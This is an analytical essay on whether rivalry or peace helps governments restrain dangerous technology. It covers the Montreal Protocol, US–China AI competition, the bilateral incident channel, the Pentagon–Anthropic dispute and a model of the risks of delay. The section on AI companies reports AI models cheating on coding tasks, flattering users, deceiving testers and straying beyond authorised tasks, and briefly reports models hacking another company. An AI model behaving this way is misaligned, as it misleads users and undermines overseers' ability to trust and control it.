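*International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) sets out the original terms of the Montreal Protocol. Countries would hold the production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut them by a fifth by 1993 and halve them by 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer. The treaty controlled production and trade because the users of CFCs were too scattered to monitor. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a government could not easily profit by refusing to join.

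Disagreements in the Montreal Protocol negotiations crossed Cold War lines. The United States wanted deep cuts, but the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed the second cut, which brought the total to half, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains*, a profile of an American negotiator, recounts that Soviet officials wanted room for the industrial expansion they had already planned. Article 2 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* let a country add the output of plants already under construction or contract to its 1986 total, provided that it had authorized them in law before 1987 and finished them by the end of 1990. This exception suited a planned economy and required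 little of the other countries.

President Reagan's cabinet was divided too, with several members opposing the deep cuts. Then the Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical, calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost. On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers". Within a week he had approved the stronger position. The calculation was probably one reason, along with pressure from Secretary of State George Shultz.

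The Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because it cost little to comply. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official estimate that complying would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. The benefits to Americans would be $3,575 billion if other countries complied and $1,373 billion if none did. The United States would therefore gain from restraint whatever its rivals chose, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because American action alone would have left the ozone layer almost as badly damaged by 2100 as no action at all.

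Industry had less to lose than it had feared. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first called the danger speculative, but it supported international limits in 1986 after companies made progress on substitutes. A treaty would create a world market for those substitutes and stop competitors from undercutting them with CFCs. The original treaty froze halons, related firefighting chemicals with military and commercial uses, without requiring cuts. This may have been because they were harder to replace, rather than because of their military uses.

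Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Influential studies suggested that the protocol's costs to the United States would far exceed its benefits, and the United States refused to ratify it. China had no obligation to reduce its emissions. Great-power rivalry was lower in 1997 than in 1987, so if rivalry had been the main obstacle, Kyoto should have been the easier agreement. Cost seems to matter more than rivalry for civilian technologies.

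The ozone agreement has also kept working as relations between the great powers have worsened. In 2016 governments amended it to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many CFCs but warm the climate. The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, after China had joined and while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air elsewhere in East Asia, so no inspector needed access to a military site. The emissions later fell.

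Great-power rivals can restrain a civilian technology together, but CFCs were an easy case because giving them up did not make a state easier to attack, and no government hoped to gain a decisive advantage by making more. Agreement still took thirteen years after the first warning. *Global environmental politics* notes that some observers blame commercial interests and national politics for delays that may already have caused irreversible damage. A technology that improves every few months would give governments much less time to agree.

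### What the calm decades left ungoverned

After 1989, governments had an unusually good chance to limit other dangerous technologies, and they often did not take it. Even after the Soviet cheating came to light, the Biological Weapons Convention still had no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The risk of great-power war was very low at the time, two months before the attacks of 11 September.

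Biologists showed some restraint. In 2011 two research groups altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers then paused similar work for a year, and the American government suspended funding for some related experiments from 2014 to 2017. But both pauses came after the viruses had been made, whereas the scientists behind the Asilomar conference stopped before doing the experiments that worried them most.

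Openness also helped dangerous knowledge spread. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that supplied a European uranium enrichment project. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. International training and trade gave Khan access to people and parts he would have struggled to find in a more closed world.

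Trager's complaint about poor regulation in these decades is therefore fair, and it suggests that governments need a motive for caution as well as room for it. But the poor regulation doesn't show that the calm years made the world more dangerous. The great powers have roughly 50,000 fewer nuclear warheads than in 1986, a larger and more certain gain than anything governments lost by neglecting biology or computing before 2014. That neglect matters more now because governments must write the missing rules while rivalry is growing.

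### A peace that may have needed the bomb

A more basic objection is that if nuclear deterrence is the main reason the great powers have not fought since 1945, their peace has depended on a weapon that a more cautious world would not have built. Defenders of the order then cannot treat its records of peace and caution as independent points in its favor. Had the Baruch Plan succeeded in 1946, for example, there would have been fewer nuclear weapons but perhaps a greater chance of a conventional war in Europe.

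The objection is strong against the view that states should have had no nuclear weapons at all, but it is a weaker defence of the arsenals they built. For decades China kept an arsenal that Kristensen and Norris call "minuscule" compared with the superpowers', and neither superpower attacked it. The United States had a harder task because it had also promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia. A small arsenal that an enemy can destroy in one strike may also invite that strike. But those needs could hardly have required 64,000 warheads, and competition between the American armed services did not make a Soviet attack less likely.

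## How US–China rivalry bears on caution with AI

The United States and China have the world's leading AI developers, and each government sees the other's progress as a threat. But they are not in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and agreed in November to maintain a trade truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If developers are now taking less care, rivalry is a more likely reason than fear of imminent war.

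People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic still disagree about whether the United States should try to build it before China does.

### Could an American lead buy time?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, wants the United States to stay well ahead partly for safety. Developers may have to pause at a critical point to make sure they can control a new system. A six-month pause would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would leave a country with a two-month lead four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects a government with the shorter lead to accept the risk and skip the pause. Once the United States is clearly winning, he wants it to offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

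Some argue that American dominance would make caution with AI easier, just as peace is usually said to. Formal models of technology races give this argument some support, since in several of them a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race. But the lead has to be long, and the best Chinese AI models that anyone can download trail the best American ones by only months.

Theft could narrow the gap further, because a spy who copies a model's files gets a finished product. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, cites a finding that the top AI companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Aschenbrenner shares this worry and wants the companies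 to tighten security immediately.

A long lead also doesn't improve safety unless the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By that reasoning, being ahead is never a reason to slow down, because slowing down would shrink the lead.

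Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China would not attack as it fell behind, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States. However, Aschenbrenner argues that the realistic alternative is a close race, not a treaty, because a few months of secret work could give a country that broke the treaty a decisive advantage.

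### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind such a race in order to show that they count against it. They argue that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence must believe that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. If both beliefs are true, a race brings three dangers:

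- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the project first, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. It would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself.
- **Loss of control.** An advantage can be decisive only if AI improves too suddenly for others to catch up. Sudden improvement also leaves developers the least time to make sure that they can correct or stop the system.
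- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled a system that could dominate other countries could also use it to dominate their own, and a race would encourage them to build it quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other side to race, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

The argument is strongest against people who hold both beliefs, such as Aschenbrenner. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages can still want to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American politicians in 2024 wanted a general technological lead rather than a race to superintelligence.

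James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the RAND collection, doubts that any AI could guarantee the destruction of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. If he is right, coming second in AI would be a serious setback but not a mortal danger, and neither country should accept much risk of disaster to come first. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders might attack a rival to prevent a breakthrough that was never possible.

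Rendall and colleagues see the same dangers of war and loss of control, and add that the United States might lose the race. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack, because many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, both countries have nuclear weapons, and a strike might not end the rival's programme. An attack would become more likely if one country's AI systems were visibly speeding up their own development. On loss of control, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

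They also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people and organisations linked to the United States invented almost the whole story. China's latest five-year plan does call for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. Both can be true, since a country can compete hard for chips, customers and military uses of AI without racing for superintelligence. But if Americans wrongly believe that China is racing, their own rush could lead China to start.

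An agreement to avoid a race would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detection because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in their essay for the RAND collection, repeat their warning that military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. The most capable models of 2026 are general-purpose products that companies sell to businesses, which suggests Vaynman and Volpe are closer to the truth.

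One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would help the United States and China see what each other's armed forces were doing. It would not slow the civilian research that might lead to superintelligence.

### Would it be safer to get there sooner?

Most of these writers treat speed as a danger, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who worked with Fuhrmann on a study of attacks on nuclear programmes, argues in the same collection that delay could be worse. States miscalculate when they cannot tell what a rival can do. Satellites can count missiles, but much AI progress is in data and code that outsiders cannot see. If there is a period when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows who is close to it, governments will have many chances to assume the worst, and Kreps would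 like to shorten that period. She also expects AGI, once it exists, to reduce misunderstandings by simulating how a rival might respond to a blockade or sanctions.

Kreps's argument depends at least as much on openness as on speed. She assumes governments can follow one another's test results and use of computing power, even if the models stay secret. A fast race that nobody could observe would be just as ambiguous and would leave less time to correct mistakes. Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up alone, and that China might prefer secrecy. The collection's editors ask whether competition itself makes openness less likely, and the secrecy of Cold War weapons programmes suggests that it does.

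A government that knows it is losing an arms race may be more dangerous than one that is unsure. Kreps cites the crises between 1945 and 1962 as examples of the effects of uncertainty, but the worst of them, the Cuban missile crisis, came after the main uncertainty about missiles was resolved. In 1961 the United States learned that it was far ahead and announced it, which gave Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

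The arrival of AGI probably would not end the ambiguity either. Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues write that many people now expect it within a decade and that a few think it is already here. If experts cannot agree on whether AGI has arrived, governments will not learn much from its arrival about who is ahead.

Brundage expected much faster progress than Kreps did, and he thinks the speed is dangerous. He forecast in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The United States and the Soviet Union took many years to develop the ideas, contacts and agreements that made their rivalry less dangerous, and he fears there will be less time with AI. His example is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before any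 leader can intervene.

### What AI companies have done

Brundage also has evidence that competition is already weakening safety. Around 2023, companies sometimes kept a finished model for many months before release. By 2025, their published reports typically described outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. Better methods might explain part of the change, but they should also have helped companies fix more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding tools from Anthropic and others sometimes cheated on the problems people gave them.

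Brundage adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is good evidence that competition leads companies to cut corners, but these companies compete mainly with one another, so much of the pressure would remain even if relations between the US and China improved.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists this among critics' complaints about the company. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Race models follow the same logic, but commercial competition is enough to explain the argument, since OpenAI and Google would be the first to benefit if Anthropic paused.

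Rivalry with China may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a long pause would fit badly with that aim. Dropping the promise removed a possible safety margin, but it does not show that Anthropic has since released a model it would once have held back.

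In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included greater deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

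The decision seems to pass the test for restraint, because OpenAI had a model to sell, a strong reason to sell it and a stated concern about how it might behave. Other motives probably contributed. A model that deceives its users is a bad product. OpenAI's models had also hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

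Competition with China did not prevent this delay. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that the company had slowed its development before and would do so again. But a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety required delaying for a year.

The Chinese company Moonshot accepted weaker performance instead of a delay. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

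This is a real safety margin, although the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot lets anyone download its models and cannot recall them, so it has more reason than OpenAI to remove dangerous skills before release. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers. Rivalry does not explain the decision, since a company that cared most about helping China compete with the United States would be unlikely to weaken its model's hacking skills.

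### What the two governments have done

Trump has described AI as a contest with one winner: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!"

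Rivalry with China is probably only part of the reason the Trump administration and others oppose regulating AI. They do warn about losing ground to competitors, but Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from light regulation whatever China did. American policy on chips also suggests mixed motives. A government that cared above all about beating China would stop it from getting advanced chips, yet the administration let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions.

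On 29 September, a week after the speech at the UN, the White House signed an AI safety accord with leading companies, made up of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

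Domestic politics best explains the accord. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules. Fear of falling behind China may be one reason the commitments are voluntary, though an administration that dislikes regulation might have preferred voluntary commitments anyway. The accord is too new to show whether a company would delay a model because an auditor objected to it.

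Chinese leaders talk more about keeping control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends on governments understanding the danger, and the essay suggests that some people in the Party do.

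Lonergan notes that China considers regime security as well as international security when it thinks about AI, so the Party also has its own reasons to worry about systems that nobody can control. Talk of responsibility also helps Chinese diplomacy. In July China launched an international AI organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and Roytburg reports that looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The essay is evidence of concern, but not yet of restraint, because publishing it did not require any Chinese developer to give anything up.

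### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Chinese side called the week's talks, which also covered trade, "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi approved the notification plan at the White House a few days later.

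The two governments describe their agreement in nearly identical terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI" instead of "SI", but the White House now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council said in November. In its account of the leaders' meeting, China added that AI "must be kept under human control". The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

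Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build. Lonergan points out that they have no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged, so she regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The 1963 hotline worked the same way. For example, if an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident.

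The United States and China agreed on a hotline without the kind of near-disaster that preceded the Soviet–American one. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that rivals can be careful before they have had a scare. But the agreement was easy to make because neither side had to give up any capability, so it is not evidence that either government would accept a slower or weaker model for the sake of safety.

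Much about the channel is still undecided or secret. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

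Penalties for staying silent may be necessary, although they would go beyond confidence-building, because a government that thinks it is ahead has a reason to keep quiet, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the direct channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could do more for safety than the channel, because better tests could prevent an incident that the channel could only help explain afterwards. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research might succeed even if every other form of cooperation fails, since whichever country came first would then be more likely to know how to control what it had built. The United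 States had a similar reason to tell the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons in 1962.

Brundage suggests three other areas where the two countries' interests overlap. Each would prefer the other to keep its AI under human control. Each has reason to want the most capable models protected from theft, at least by terrorists and smaller states. Neither benefits if a widely available model helps someone make a biological weapon. Unlike a hotline, rules in these areas would restrict developers, but they would still leave both countries free to compete.

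It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place, but Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

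The two presidents still disagreed about regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. A leaders' meeting also differs from a session between officials who know the technology. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. In the accompanying article, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on those requirements would create a safety margin, unlike the September agreement.

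Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see this as a threat to the improvement in relations. Brundage would check compliance with any later agreement to limit AI partly by tracking specialised chips, which very few companies make. He expects tracking to become more complicated if China builds its own supply chain, though still possible as long as advanced chip factories remain so expensive. Export controls give China more reason to build that supply chain. They may lengthen the American lead that Aschenbrenner wants while making it harder to verify a deal under which both countries could safely slow down.

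## What a great-power war would change for AI

American controls on chip exports rely on factories that a war could disable. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors that American companies use to train and run advanced AI, and Taiwan is also the most likely place for a war between the United States and China to start. A war there would slow AI development by cutting off the supply of new chips. It would also give both governments strong reasons to take control of any development that continued and to accept more risk in it.

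### A sudden shortage of chips

In 2022 Taiwan had about 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, and South Korea had nearly all the rest. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, published these estimates in 2024. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 and the American share to rise from zero to 28%. AI depends on Taiwan even more than the 69% figure suggests, because South Korean factories make few of the leading AI chips.

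Chipmaking capacity outside Taiwan is growing. TSMC began large-scale production in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer made there for its Blackwell AI chips. But each processor still needed advanced packaging, which joins it to its memory, and TSMC did nearly all of that in Taiwan. Most of the memory came from South Korea, and a war in the region might cut off that supply too.

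A blockade could stop the Taiwanese factories without damaging them, because Taiwan imports almost all its energy. China could not easily keep them running after an invasion, since they depend on machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and engineers who might have left.

The chips already in data centres would keep working. If the world's stock of AI chips had been doubling every year, two years without new ones would leave a quarter of the expected stock, but as much computing power as developers had when the war began. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms, and governments would probably move chips from chatbots to intelligence and weapons. A shortage of new chips would therefore slow the development of the largest new models more than military uses of existing ones.

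A wartime chip shortage might also narrow the American lead. American companies buy most of TSMC's AI chips, while export controls have already pushed Chinese companies towards less advanced chips made in China. The United States would start the war with many more chips but would lose more of the expected growth in its supply. In several of the race models, the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. Both governments might then use the extra time created by the shortage to try to get ahead rather than to do safety research.

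### Wartime powers over AI companies

The main American power comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that the government could demand priority access to an AI company's existing model, which is a routine use of the law. It could also force the company to take on new work, or decide who gets its services and on what conditions. The government used its power to allocate goods to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has barely used it since.

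It is much less clear that a president could make a company retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The Act does not plainly allow the government to demand a product that a company doesn't make, and the regulations normally let companies refuse such orders. Courts might also treat decisions about training as protected speech. But Rozenshtein points out that an official doesn't need to win in court if the threat alone changes a company's behaviour.

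Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House bill would extend it for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced new funding under another part of the Act on 8 October, so at least that part was still in use. In a great-power war the president would certainly declare an emergency, and Congress could quickly renew any expired power. Congress could also restore older powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original Act let the government requisition property and set prices, but Congress allowed those powers to lapse in 1953.

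China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian property and impose controls on industries including energy and information networks once it orders a mobilisation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in peacetime as well. Chinese companies have little prospect of challenging such orders in court.

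State control could make AI development more or less careful. A single national programme would end the race among domestic companies, and it could guard its models against theft better than a company that sells to the public. But it would probably shut out independent testers, and officials trying to win a war would set its deadlines. Those officials would also have reason to accept more danger. In the earlier worked example of a race, a state would accept a 9% risk of disaster if it saw a 10% chance of war, and a 37% risk if war were certain.

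### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American military objected to limits that Anthropic had placed on its Claude models. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to use models free of company restrictions on lawful military uses. On 24 February he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic kept its limits.

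According to Lawfare, the government apparently dropped that threat three days later and announced that it would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Treating Claude as a danger to national defence is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, which treated it as essential. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

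Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully. She called the government's record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic after the designation did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

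The appeals court in Washington was reviewing a designation under a separate law, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

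This dispute began before the war with Iran. Hegseth's instructions came in January, and the United States attacked on 28 February, the day after the government announced the designation. But the fighting affected the court case. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but it refused to suspend the designation because that would have meant managing how the military got vital AI "during an active military conflict".

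The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The appeals judges noted that the two sides had already disagreed about whether the contract allowed some military operations. This concern about reliability is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Anthropic on military work, as it also did.

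The dispute is only modest evidence about restraint in a great-power war. Anthropic's limits concerned how the military used Claude, not how carefully the company developed it, and Lin thought the government was punishing a critic. Iran is also not a great power. But Anthropic still lost its military contracts, a competitor was ready to step in, and judges were reluctant to interfere while troops were fighting. In a war with China, the government would have a stronger case for compulsion, and the courts would probably defer to it more.

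### Whether a war could lead to better institutions

Great-power wars have also made new institutions possible. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the European powers began to settle disputes at meetings known as the Concert of Europe. The First World War led to the League of Nations, and the Second to the United Nations and, a few years later, NATO. A future war might make the survivors more willing to accept limits on AI, much as the gas attacks of the First World War helped bring about the Geneva Protocol.

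In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The leading state after a great war is much stronger than the others but cannot expect its lead to last, so it can gain by binding itself to rules. Weaker states agree to cooperate, and in return the leader promises not to dominate or abandon them.

Ikenberry thinks this bargain is more likely when the leading state's advantage is very large, because that state can more easily give up immediate gains for a lasting order. He also thinks it is more likely when the main states are democracies, because their politics are open enough for other governments to see what they intend, and their leaders find it harder to break a commitment unnoticed.

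Both conditions were strongest among the Western powers in 1945, and those powers built the most extensive institutions. In 1815 Britain led the victors, but most of its partners were monarchies whose promises depended heavily on the ruler. In 1919 the United States was strong and its main European allies were democracies, but the Senate kept the country out of the League of Nations, which shows that favourable conditions are not enough.

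A war between nuclear powers would probably not meet even these conditions. If the fighting stayed limited, both sides would keep their arsenals, and neither could dictate terms. The Korean War ended in an armistice and produced no new order. If the fighting escalated, the main belligerents might be too damaged to lead anyone. West Germany and Japan became democracies under occupation, and it is hard to imagine a country that still had nuclear weapons being occupied. Ikenberry himself wrote in 2008 that nuclear deterrence had ended great-power war as a way to replace one international order with another.

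A clear victory through superior AI would create the gap in power but might remove the motive for restraint. In Ikenberry's theory, the leading state accepts limits because ruling by force takes a lot of resources and the state's advantage will fade. A government that could use AI to police other countries with few resources and to preserve its lead would have less reason to bargain.

The settlement of 1945 produced useful institutions for trade and diplomacy but did not control nuclear weapons, the most dangerous technology of the time. The Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, failed in 1946. A future war might likewise produce such institutions and still leave AI without limits.

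### Whether delay means building AI in worse conditions

If peace favours caution but may not last, waiting is risky, because a government that postpones advanced AI might end up building it during a war or in the bitter years afterwards. The example below uses invented numbers to show how bad those conditions would have to be for waiting to be a mistake.

Suppose that building a powerful AI system now carries a 20% risk of disaster, and that ten more years of safety research would reduce this to 12% if peace holds. At a war risk of 2% a year, roughly the historical rate, the chance of ten peaceful years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Let *q* be the risk of disaster if a war comes first. Waiting is then worse than building now if

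0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × *q* > 20%.

This requires *q* to exceed about 56%, almost three times the present risk. If ten years of peace would lower the risk only to 17%, the threshold falls to about 33%. The threshold also depends on how likely war is.

| War risk each year | Threshold for *q* if peace lowers the risk to 12% | Threshold for *q* if peace lowers it to 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 48% |
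| 2% | 56% | 33% |
| 4% | 36% | 26% |

The case for hurrying therefore depends on both the risk of war and how well people would use the extra time. The right-hand column is plausible, since governments left much of biology ungoverned in the calm decades after 1989.

The example assumes that building now would not cause a war, although a rival might attack a project that seemed close to success. If hurrying carried a 5% chance of starting a war before the system was ready, the 56% threshold would rise to 69%. The example also assumes that one decision-maker can choose to wait, but a rival might build the system during the delay. It counts a war in the ninth year the same as one in the first, even though most of the safety research would be finished by the ninth. It assumes that people build AI soon after the war, but a chip shortage might force them to wait longer. It also ignores the war's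 victims and the benefits of having AI sooner, which might include preventing the war.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model in *Racing to the precipice*, gives those benefits great weight in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks what timing would be best for people now alive. The average person in his model has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would therefore give people more expected years of life than never launching it, even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97%.

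Waiting can be better still when research is making the technology safer, but the best delay in his basic model is usually less than ten years. In the example above, the best choice under his formula would be not to wait. The formula gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, so more than a fifth of people would die during a ten-year wait that reduced the risk of disaster by only eight percentage points. At the actual rate that Bostrom cites, 170,000 deaths a day, the share would be only about 8%, so the formula overstates how many people would die during a wait this short.

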